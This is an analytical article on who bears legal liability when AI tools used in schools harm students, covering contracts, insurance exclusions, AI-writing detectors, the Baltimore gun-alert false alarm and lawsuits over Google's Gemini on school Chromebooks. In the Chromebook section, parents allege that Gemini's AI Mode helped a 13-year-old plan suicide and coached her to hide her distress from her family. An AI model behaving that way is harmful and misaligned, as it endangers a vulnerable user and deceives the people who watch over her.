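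Under the agreement, the vendor may alert the teacher of the girl practising fractions, since the teacher is an authorised user. But it generally cannot give the girl's details to the police for her safety until a school employee with the right authority declares an emergency. The school can probably avoid this delay by giving the vendor standing instructions beforehand, since the agreement allows disclosures that the school directs.

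The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a voluntary template for public bodies, focuses much more on whether the AI works. The vendor must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before delivery, in the school's own environment if the school asks. It must also check its data for bias, state how accurate the system is, keep logs and let staff override or stop the system. The school may audit the system once a year and after any substantial modification. A vendor that doesn't fix defects by the school's deadline is in default.

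The technical documentation must also describe any third-party pre-trained system inside the product and its licence, so the school would learn which model it was buying. The rule on later changes is weaker because it requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A vendor that planned from the start to switch models might therefore avoid a new assessment.

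The EU clauses do little more than the American agreement to settle financial liability. The vendor indemnifies the school against claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights", which probably doesn't cover a physical injury. The clauses don't cap liability or require insurance, so the rest of the contract has to deal with both. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update really minor and complained that the accompanying commentary doesn't help buyers fit the clauses into their wider contract. A lighter version of the clauses exists for AI that is not high-risk, but a school buying a maths chatbot could still choose the full version, because the parties can agree to stricter terms than the law requires.

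England's Department for Education issued *Generative AI: product safety expectations* in January 2025 and turned them into standards in January 2026. A product for pupils should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, adjust to the pupil's age, alert staff to signs that a child may be at risk and direct the child to help. Vendors should test with a realistic range of users, and test again before they release a new version or model. The 2026 revision added material on mental health, emotional dependence, manipulation and pupils who let the AI do their thinking.

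These standards are guidance and don't give a school or a pupil a right to compensation. A school can change this by making compliance a warranty in its contract. Without that warranty, a vendor that falls short may not have broken any promise to the school, unless it advertised that it complied.

| Harm | US data agreement | EU high-risk clauses | English product standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reply to a student in distress, or a missed alert | Omitted, apart from limits on sharing data in an emergency | Covered by risk management, testing and human oversight | Covered most directly |
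| False finding of cheating | Only a route to correct the record | Accuracy, staff override and, optionally, an explanation of the decision | Little beyond general testing |
| Biased grading or placement | Omitted | Bias checks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups | Testing with a range of users |
| False alarm from a safety filter | Omitted | Accuracy and human oversight | Alerts required, but no maximum error rate |
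| Leak or misuse of data | Covered in detail | Covered, with an indemnity | Covered, alongside data protection law |
| Compensation for an injured student | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

### Insurers are excluding AI

An indemnity from a small vendor is worth little without insurance. INSURICA's *AI in Education*, a broker's guide, explains which policies might apply. General liability insurance may cover an injury, cyber insurance a data breach, and school leaders' professional insurance a failure to supervise or a discrimination claim. Until recently most such policies didn't mention AI, so they arguably covered AI losses by default, a situation insurance lawyers call "silent AI".

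In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower one applies to a company's products and completed work, so schools should look for it in a vendor's policy. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed by April to use these forms or their own equivalents. By mid-year, state records showed 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states.

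The figure comes from insurers' filings with state regulators, so it shows that insurers may use the exclusions, not how many customers have one. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Many American districts also get their cover from pools that they run jointly, which write their own terms. Still, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies as well, and that most policyholders had not checked theirs. In August *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement cover from an admitted (state-licensed) insurer.

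If a student harms herself after a chatbot's reply, the broadest exclusion would probably defeat a claim under the vendor's general liability policy. The school's coverage is less certain. The family may argue that a teacher failed to supervise by ignoring an alert, while the insurer argues that the whole claim arises out of the chatbot. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, which favours the insurer.

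It is unclear whether the exclusion covers cheating detectors. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". A detector's score of 87% for an essay may or may not count as a response. An older statistical tool that predicts which students will drop out probably falls outside the definition. As of July, there was no leading case on how courts would read these exclusions.

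W.R. Berkley wrote a wider "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It excludes claims over almost any use of AI, any failure to spot AI content from someone else, and the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. A school with that exclusion could lose cover for a badly written AI rule as well as for a bad AI tool.

Insurers have reason to worry, because one faulty system can cause thousands of identical claims at once, Lyons notes, and they have few past losses from which to set a price. A weakness in a popular model could affect thousands of schools on the same day. Even Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

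A vendor's certificate of insurance usually shows the policies and their limits but not every exclusion, so the school should ask for the exclusions. Salko's *AI Liability Risks for Educational Institutions* (2026), written for the insurer United Educators, suggests having lawyers confirm that contracts contain suitable insurance and indemnity clauses. Public bodies should also check their own insurance. In *AI, Risk, and the Public Sector*, Hiett describes having to find insurance for a public agency's chatbot at short notice.

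### AllHere and the limits of a good contract

In March 2024 Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent of Los Angeles Unified, launched a chatbot called Ed, which was supposed to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages. The start-up AllHere was building it as part of a $6 million project. By June the company had lost its chief executive and furloughed most of its staff, and the district shelved Ed. A whistleblower at the company had also raised concerns about how it handled student data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

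In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million (Fittes, 2024, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*). In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, but in March 2026 the Los Angeles Times (2026) still described her as having pleaded not guilty.

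The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) reported in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* that the search was related to the AllHere contract. Prosecutors have not charged Carvalho, who denies wrongdoing.

The district puts its loss so far at about $3 million (Blume, 2026, *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*). Even the strongest warranty or indemnity would have done little to recover it, because customers of a bankrupt company usually have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. One creditor, a consultant who had helped AllHere win the contract, says the company owes her $630,000. The fraud charges concern investors, so any money a court orders the founder to repay would probably go to them.

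Some precautions protect a school even if its vendor goes bankrupt. Paying only for work already delivered limits the loss. The district had paid AllHere about half the value of the project, for services already provided. A school can also keep its own copies of student data and conversation logs. Insurance may still pay after a vendor has closed, but professional policies often cover only claims made while the policy is in force, which is why the strong clause requires cover for several years afterwards. Checking a vendor's accounts is worthwhile, but the figures may be false. Prosecutors say Smith-Griffin lied to investors about AllHere's revenue.

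If Ed had harmed a student, the family would have faced a bankrupt vendor and a school district with some protection from lawsuits. Los Angeles has since become far more cautious. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the district surprised its own school board in September 2026 by announcing that software now blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets.

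## The school's own duties: rules, staff review and alerts

A vendor can go bankrupt, but a public school district will usually still exist when a family seeks to hold someone accountable. The district also has duties under its own rules and under state and federal law, beyond those its contracts create.

### Policies, acceptable-use rules and consent forms

A school's AI policy is mainly a set of instructions to staff about which tools they may use, what student data they may enter and which decisions they may not leave to software. As their employer, the school can discipline staff who ignore the policy, but it doesn't bind the vendor or the model provider, since neither agreed to it. An injured student usually can't sue just because a teacher broke the policy, but her lawyer can use the policy as evidence of what careful staff would have done.

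Acceptable-use rules for students typically forbid cheating, bypassing filters and entering personal information, and a student who breaks them may lose her account or face discipline. Schools often ask a parent to sign the rules as well. The signature helps to prove that the family received them, and it gives the school an argument like OpenAI's in the Raine case, that the student's own misuse contributed to her injury. That argument is weak against the girl practising fractions, because typing that she doesn't see the point of being here any more breaks no ordinary rule.

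A parental consent form permits the school to do something, such as send a child's data to a vendor, and some forms add a promise not to sue. In *Safety Review of AI Tools in Education* (2026), the California school law firm Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost lists a "school district liability waiver" among the key parts of parental consent to AI tools. The firm also suggests that districts consider limiting their liability when software monitors students' messages for threats.

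American courts disagree about whether such a waiver binds the child. Courts in Washington and New Jersey, among other states, have refused to let a parent give up a child's claim before an injury happens. In 2002, the highest court of Massachusetts enforced a release signed by the father of a sixteen-year-old cheerleader, who had sued the city over an injury in practice. Maryland's highest court also enforced a parent's waiver in 2013, in a case about a warehouse store's play area.

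A waiver for classroom AI would probably face difficulty in court even in the states that enforce waivers, because cheerleading is voluntary and a child can hardly refuse a maths assignment. In 1988 the Washington Supreme Court struck down releases that school districts had required from student athletes, partly because schools provide an important public service and families had no power to bargain. Releases also seldom cover gross negligence, and one that names only the school does not protect the vendor. A release that does not bind the child may still bar her parents' own claim for her medical bills.

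A consent form's explanation of the tool is probably more valuable than its waiver. A parent who has read that nobody checks the alerts after 4 p.m. can at least monitor the conversation herself.

### "A member of staff must check the output"

Many AI policies rely heavily on the rule that a member of staff must check the output. Model providers' terms push schools towards this rule. Anthropic's terms, for example, make a qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of a high-stakes decision. The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk tools. The European Commission's revised guidance for schools also covers oversight, but Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* explains that it is not binding.

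A rule requiring staff review protects students only if reviewers' working conditions let them check the software's output properly. Suppose a teacher has 150 students who each write a 600-word essay, and software suggests the marks. Reading the essays at a normal pace takes about seven hours. If the school bought the software to cut her marking to an hour and a half, she can't read them all and ends up approving marks that look plausible.

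The reviewer also needs evidence apart from the software's conclusion. A teacher who has the essay and the rubric can work out a mark herself, but a cheating detector's score gives her little to inspect unless she also has the student's drafts. She also has to be free to disagree with the software. If she can accept a suggested placement with one click but has to justify a rejection in writing to the head of department, most suggestions will stand.

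Research outside schools gives little reason to rely on a staff review rule alone. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide that oversight. They tend to accept the software's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had led them to think an open valve was closed. A teacher who approves 150 marks in an hour and a half is in a similar position when a parent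 complains. The school would do better to have her read fewer essays properly, such as every one near a grade boundary and a random sample of the rest.

### AI-writing detectors

AI-writing detectors estimate whether software wrote a text. Their makers mostly train their own classifiers, so there is often no separate model provider to hold responsible. The makers control how accurate the score is, and the school decides whether to use a detector and what consequences a score can have.

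Current AI detectors are very good at distinguishing unedited human writing from unedited AI writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human-written texts from a public benchmark and 200 texts from recent AI models. Both tools classified all 400 correctly. With only 200 human texts, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1.5%. A public benchmark is also a fairly easy test because the makers can tune their products on it.

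Admissions essays are closer to students' ordinary work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the same two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors labelled very few of them "AI". Pangram's error rate was much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". GPTZero's was about ten times higher when they counted "mixed" and accepted less confident results. A school that treats "mixed" as a sign of cheating is therefore using a much less reliable tool than advertised.

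Detectors do worst on writing that a student has polished with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested published abstracts after light AI editing of a kind that many teachers would accept. Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. The paper warns that students who are learning English and use AI to translate face an added risk. By contrast, more than 96% of the AI-written versions escaped both detectors after being "humanised". A student who used AI only to tidy her grammar may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submitted AI-written work and disguised it.

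AI had helped edit the abstracts, so flagging them was not exactly a mistake. But a school is wrong to treat a flag as proof that a student broke a rule, because the flag doesn't show whether the teacher allowed that help. A school that uses a detector therefore needs a policy stating how much AI help is acceptable in each assignment.

Small error rates also add up. Washington State University's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. The university estimated that a 1% false-alarm rate would mean almost 1,500 wrongly flagged assignments, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). If errors fall at random at that rate, a student who hands in 30 assignments a year has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false flag. But errors may well cluster on students with a particular writing style, who would then face repeated accusations.

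Washington State University's hearing boards seem to have reviewed AI cases carefully. Between 2023 and 2025, they found students "not responsible" in a third of these cases because the detector was the only evidence. But those students had already gone through an accusation and a hearing. The university cancelled its contract for the detector in February 2026. Yale and Vanderbilt have also switched off Turnitin's detector.

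Turnitin rated an Adelphi University student's essay as "100 per cent" AI-generated, while two other detectors rated it entirely human. A New York court annulled the university's finding against the student in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026). An AI-written news brief, DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), says the court ruled for the student because the university had not given him the appeal its procedures promised and had relied too heavily on Turnitin. This is only a trial court's decision, but it suggests that a private university's written rules can help a student when the university breaks them.

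Schools have won in court when they had evidence beyond an AI detector score. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to change a student's grade and disciplinary record. Besides a detector result, the school had a revision history showing that he had spent far less time on the work than his classmates, and his citations included books that didn't exist. In Dubai, a court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references, according to Ali in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*.

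Turnitin tells teachers not to use its score as the sole basis for action against a student. This is good advice, but it also leaves the teacher responsible if she follows a wrong score.

### The Baltimore County gun alert

Baltimore County Public Schools has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software scans security-camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 the software flagged Taki Allen, a sixteen-year-old who was eating crisps with teammates outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The sequence below combines the district's timeline, from its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), with the students' later complaint, which *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarises.

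| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software | Flagged an object in Allen's hand, with a 90% probability of a gun |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Looked at the image and forwarded the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative | Saw no gun and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Saw the original alert and reported it to the school's police officer |
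| After 7:17 p.m. | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | County police | Arrived to look for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The complaint alleges that officers with guns drawn ordered Allen and three teammates to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Body-camera footage shows officers "second guessing" the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The police department defended the officers' actions.

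Omnilert's staff, whose job was to check the image, misread it, and the principal at first missed that the alert had been cancelled. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated that November, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a link in a text message and enlarged the image, and the inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation text. The principal said she noticed it only after she had tried to reach safety staff and had spoken to the police. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the launch, but got no attendance logs and could not verify this.

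The vendor, Omnilert, called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Within about a week the district had promised more training and said it sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes". A year later, after the students sued, Omnilert told a newspaper that it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

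The vendor and the superintendent were right in a narrow sense, since the software is supposed to pass doubtful images to people. But if "the system" excludes both the people who misread the alert and the text messages that misled one of them, it can hardly ever fail. The principal partly fits Elish's description, because she received a message she was not supposed to act on, in a format that could hide the correction. She also had more control than a typical crumple zone, because the correction had reached her more than ten minutes earlier, and Baltimore County Public Schools says its protocol left the decision to call the police to the central safety office.

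Changing the alert itself, for example so that a cancellation replaces the image, would probably have prevented the armed response more reliably than further training. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and moving staff from text messages to Omnilert's app. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose sending cancellations straight into the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. Omnilert and the district could build the connection to the dispatch system, but the police would have to carry out the checks.

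Reviewing these alerts is hard partly because real threats are rare. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required police. The complaint describes the rest as false positives, but Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Either way, reviewers could easily mistake a rare real gun for another harmless object.

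Raising the threshold would cut false alarms but miss more guns. Omnilert faces another lawsuit, filed in May 2026 by a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's pistol. The student says the company did not adequately disclose that camera placement, lighting and distance limit what the software can detect.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects, not race. That reasoning is incomplete, because a system can make more mistakes about one group without recording anyone's race, and the only way to find out is to compare error rates. That comparison wouldn't answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

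On 17 November 2026, the students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They allege that the district used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They seek damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for verification, cancellation and training.

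### When immunity protects a school

In the United States, governmental immunity blocks many ordinary injury claims against public schools. The rules vary, but many states distinguish discretionary acts, which require judgement, from ministerial acts, which an official must perform in a prescribed way. Immunity usually covers a poor decision about how to supervise a corridor, but not a failure to carry out a fixed instruction. In many states it doesn't cover wilful misconduct either.

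A precise written rule can increase a school's legal risk. A rule that "staff should respond appropriately to alerts" leaves room for judgement and probably preserves immunity. A rule that "staff must telephone a parent within one hour of an alert" creates a ministerial duty, meaning one that leaves no room for judgement, and a teacher who forgets may expose the district to a claim. A district's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep rules vague even when a precise rule would protect students better.

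A monitoring tool may have a similar effect. Krent, Etchingham and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI Goes to School* that a school loses much of its discretion once software that scans students' messages for signs of suicide or violence has sent it a specific warning. Courts have often excused schools because nobody could have foreseen the harm, and that argument is much harder to make after an alert. The North Carolina Chromebook case also involves a monitoring alert.

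A school may have a duty to act on an alert even when the student is at home. Under the traditional approach, a school's duty to protect a student ended when she left its custody, but some courts now base the duty on the special relationship between school and student. In *Eisel*, a 1991 case, Maryland's highest court held that a school that knew of a student's suicidal intentions could be liable even though she died off school grounds. If the girl practising fractions lived in Maryland, her school might have to act on an alert about her message at nine in the evening.

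Buying the tool can also create a duty because families come to rely on it. Krent and colleagues compare this to a New York case in which the police supplied a crossing guard, then failed to send a replacement or warn the school when the guard was ill. A mother had stopped walking her child across the road because she trusted the guard, and the court let her sue after a car hit the child. Parents who have heard that software monitors students for signs of self-harm may likewise be less watchful.

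A 2019 article argues that a school which follows the software's recommendations should escape liability, including when the software raises no alert. The article accepts the vendors' claims of effectiveness rather readily. Its argument is a prediction about what courts will do, and a judge might be less generous to a school that knew its filter missed a lot of messages.

Kenwood shows a danger in a duty to act on alerts. If ignoring an alert is legally riskier than passing it on, staff will pass on almost everything, and teenagers may end up facing armed police. A better protocol would require a named person to open every alert within ten minutes, check whether anyone has cancelled it, and then judge how to respond. Opening and checking would be ministerial acts, while the choice of response would probably stay discretionary. A school that can't staff this at night should switch the chatbot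 off then.

State law may cap what a family can recover even where immunity doesn't apply. In Maryland, a county school board generally can't plead immunity against claims of $400,000 or less, but it can above that amount. Texas allows injury claims against school districts only over motor vehicles, and caps those at $100,000 per person. A Texas family whose child was permanently injured after a chatbot's reply would ordinarily have no state negligence claim against the district.

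State caps don't apply to federal civil rights claims such as the Kenwood students' claims of unlawful search and seizure. But plaintiffs suing a local government have to show that one of its policies or customs caused the violation, and individual officials are immune unless they broke clearly established law.

### Duties that a contract cannot remove

American public schools must comply with disability and civil rights law regardless of their vendors' terms. Federal regulations forbid schools that receive federal money from discriminating "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". If a placement tool systematically puts bilingual children in lower groups, the district can't defend itself by saying the vendor designed the tool. If a student's disability plan lets her use writing software, the school can't use a detector score to justify punishing her for using that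 software. The district must also still provide an appropriate education to a child with a disability, even if an AI tutor was supposed to deliver part of it.

Students can't always get compensation when a school breaches these duties. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that individuals who sue under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes, must prove intentional discrimination, which is difficult when the cause is a biased algorithm. In 2022 it ruled out damages for emotional distress under several of these laws, including the main disability law for federally funded schools. In 2025 it made disability claims somewhat easier by holding that students don't have to prove that their school acted in bad faith.

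England has no general equivalent of American immunity for school negligence and no cap on damages, although judges give teachers room for reasonable professional judgement. A school there can't use a waiver to avoid liability for a negligent injury. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty to her was "non-delegable", so the council could be liable for the contractor's carelessness even if it had chosen the contractor carefully.

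It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers a vendor's chatbot. The judgment concerned teaching and supervision that the school had undertaken to provide, and a lesson in which an AI tutor replaces the teacher is close to that. The reasoning is harder to apply to a maths exercise at nine in the evening, when the girl is at home with her parents.

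## Product settings and defaults: the Google Chromebook lawsuits

A school can supervise only what its software lets it see and switch off. The software company decides which settings exist, whether they are on or off by default, and how many features each one controls. In late 2026, two groups of parents sued Google over such decisions.

Google trains the Gemini models and supplies the classroom software, search engine and operating system on Chromebooks, cheap laptops that schools lend to millions of students. Because Google is both the model provider and the vendor, the argument over who controlled the settings is mostly between Google and the schools.

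### The North Carolina family's account

The first case concerns a 13-year-old girl whom her lawyers call Emma. No court has tested her parents' account, and the full chat records are not public. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers say that Google's AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation with Gemini, first appeared when she ran an ordinary search on her school Chromebook. She began using it heavily in December 2025 and by March 2026 was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her parents allege that it convinced her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

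Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, which included AI Mode, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Her parents say they did not know she could use Gemini.

On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document Emma had started more than a month earlier. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and saw her writing a farewell letter. Her father intervened, and Emma survived.

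The New Indian Express reported that the school notified the parents, but the lawyers say the warning came from a counsellor who had left nine months earlier and still received alerts because of a misconfigured setting. If the lawyers are right, the parents were warned largely by luck, since people often ignore messages from an old job. Nobody has said publicly whether any current staff also received the alert.

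The parents sued Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet. They filed in a California state court on 2 November, and the case moved to federal court two days later, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) lists eight claims:

- strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness) for a defective design, and for failure to warn
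- negligent design, negligent failure to warn and general negligence
- fraudulent concealment
- negligent infliction of emotional distress
- breach of California's companion chatbot law

The product claims depend partly on whether the court treats a chatbot as a product. The companion chatbot claim relies on a law, in force since January 2026, that requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and Google will presumably argue that AI Mode is a search tool. The parents can answer that thousands of messages a month look more like a relationship than like searching.

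The concealment claim rests on what Google's leaders knew. The parents allege that executives rushed out the Gemini 3 Flash model in December 2025 despite knowing it was dangerous. They cite tests by KORA, a non-profit research group, in which the model handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time and scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor. Those are the parents' figures, and AI Mode may behave differently from the tested model because Google can add its own filters.

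Google told the news agency AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It also argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, called the safeguards "obviously insufficient" because Emma could keep going back.

Google's age limit for outside developers who use the Gemini API makes its position more awkward. Google kept that limit in May 2025, and seven months later a 13-year-old was talking to Gemini on a school laptop. Google can reply that it controls the safeguards in its own product and can't vouch for those of outside developers, which is a reasonable distinction if its own safeguards work.

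The parents did not sue the school, the district or the monitoring company. Immunity may have been one reason. Their lawyers also present the school as another party from which Google withheld information, alleging that Google lets adult consumers see full transcripts of their chats but withholds the same records for student accounts. Google can still blame the school at trial even though the school is not a defendant, and it can cite the out-of-date alert list as evidence.

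### Who could switch off what

The table compares the controls available when Emma used AI Mode with those that will exist under a policy Google announced on 3 November 2026.

| Party | December 2025 to March 2026 | Under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Whether student accounts got AI Mode; whether schools got a separate switch for it; how it answered a child in distress; whether anyone received an alert or a transcript | The same powers. Search and the Gemini tools start switched off, but AI in Search still has no switch of its own |
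| School | Blocking the Gemini app and ChatGPT, which it did; blocking Google Search altogether; evening use of the laptop; the list of people who receive alerts | Turning on Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook or Gemini in Classroom. Turning on Search brings its AI features too |
| Monitoring company | What its software scans and what triggers an alert | Unchanged |
| Parents | House rules for a laptop that they did not know had a chatbot | Unchanged, with no consent setting |

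The school's row depends on whether schools could turn off AI Mode or AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above search results), which the two sides may well dispute. The parents allege that nobody could. *Edtech experts scratch their heads as Google Search becomes unavailable* (Rogelberg, 2026) likewise reported that schools can't disable either feature within Search. But *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Los Angeles Unified disabled AI Overviews on its students' devices in November 2026, though the district may have used its own filter.

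If a filter could also have stopped AI Mode a year earlier, Google will argue that Emma's school had the means to protect her and overlooked it. The parents can persuasively reply that a workaround each district's technicians must discover for themselves is a poor substitute for an off switch, and that the school had already made its wishes clear by blocking two chatbots.

Another case brought by the same lawyers shows how much it matters whether a school can block a service. Tech Policy Press' *Meta Verdict Sharpens Edtech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks* describes *Z.G. v. Google*, in which an anonymous predator allegedly reached a ten-year-old through the chat platform Discord on a school Chromebook. Google can more easily blame the school in that case because Discord is a separate site that schools can block, whereas blocking AI Mode would apparently have meant blocking the search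 engine that students used for their homework.

### From on by default to off by default

Google has repeatedly changed its defaults for schools. In 2025 it announced that Gemini would be on by default for the new school year, but didn't follow through. In August 2026 it switched Gemini on for many students without asking their schools first, and several administrators learned of the change afterwards. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* explains that the change applied only to schools that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, so it probably would not have reached Emma's school. Common Sense Media, which reviews children's media and technology, had rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk" in January, partly because it treated an eleven-year-old and a school leaver alike.

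After months of complaints, Google changed its default settings. In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Phillips (2026), who runs Google's education business, announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for school pupils' accounts until an administrator turned them on. Phillips wrote that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. The announcement came a day after Emma's parents sued and a day before their lawyers publicised the case, so the lawsuit probably didn't prompt it.

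According to EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts* (2026), Rogelberg reported that the change would take effect early in 2027, though Google had announced no exact date. The old settings presumably remain in place until then.

Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) reports that a school that turns on Google Search has to accept the AI features inside it. In practice, the school can have Search with AI Mode or no Google Search. Some reports suggested a broader condition, that a school would have to turn on the Gemini app to keep Search, but the Claims Journal account fits Google's announcement better.

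If Emma's school had operated under the new policy, its administrators would have left the Gemini app off and kept ChatGPT blocked, as they did before. They would probably have turned Search on, because students need to look things up. Emma would then have found AI Mode on her laptop, as she did in December 2025. The main difference would have been a record that someone at the school had turned Search on.

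The new default protects students in schools where nobody changes it. It also makes administrators aware that they have a decision to make, which the August change did not. But schools that keep the default lose Search, so most will probably turn it on within days.

The parents may have trouble using the new policy as evidence. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. A judge may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the defendant controlled the feature or could have changed it, if the defendant denies this. California's courts have been more willing to admit such evidence in strict liability cases, so the move to federal court may matter. If Google argues that a separate default for students was impractical, the parents could use its announcement to challenge that claim.

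### Whether a bundled opt-in makes the school responsible

Google describes the new policy as giving schools "more choice, not less". If another student comes to harm in 2027, Google will be able to say that the student's school turned Search on after years of public debate about AI and children. It made a similar argument in July 2025, when it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over Chromebook data, arguing that it had the schools' consent and didn't need the parents', according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025).

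The argument has some force, because schools have alternatives. A Chromebook can use other search engines, and an administrator who turns on Search now knows that AI Mode comes with it. A school that makes that choice should at least tell parents about AI Mode, decide whether students may use it at night and check that its alerts go to people who still work there, all of which are within its control.

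Still, turning on a bundle shows little about whether the buyer wanted each part of it. American courts have dealt with a related question about optional safety equipment. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court considered the case of a school bus driver who was severely injured when a colleague reversed a bus into her in the company's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra, and the bus company had declined it. The court held that the bus was not defective without the alarm because the company knew the bus and the alarm well, the bus was not unreasonably dangerous without the alarm in some normal uses, and the company could weigh the alarm's costs and benefits for its own yard.

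Google would be in a similar position if it offered Search with and without AI Mode and a district picked the version with it, but Google doesn't offer a version without it. A district also knows much less about the risk than a bus company knows about its own yard, particularly if the district can't read the conversations. Courts in other states need not follow the New York bus case, but its reasoning suggests that a buyer's decision protects the manufacturer only when the buyer could have chosen a safer version.

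Google's best reply is that AI is now part of how its search engine works, and that the real alternative to Search is a competitor's search engine. This reply is more convincing if schools can switch easily. Tech Policy Press reports that 93% of American school districts planned to buy Chromebooks in 2025. A district can change its search engine without replacing its laptops, but it would have to check the new engine's AI features too.

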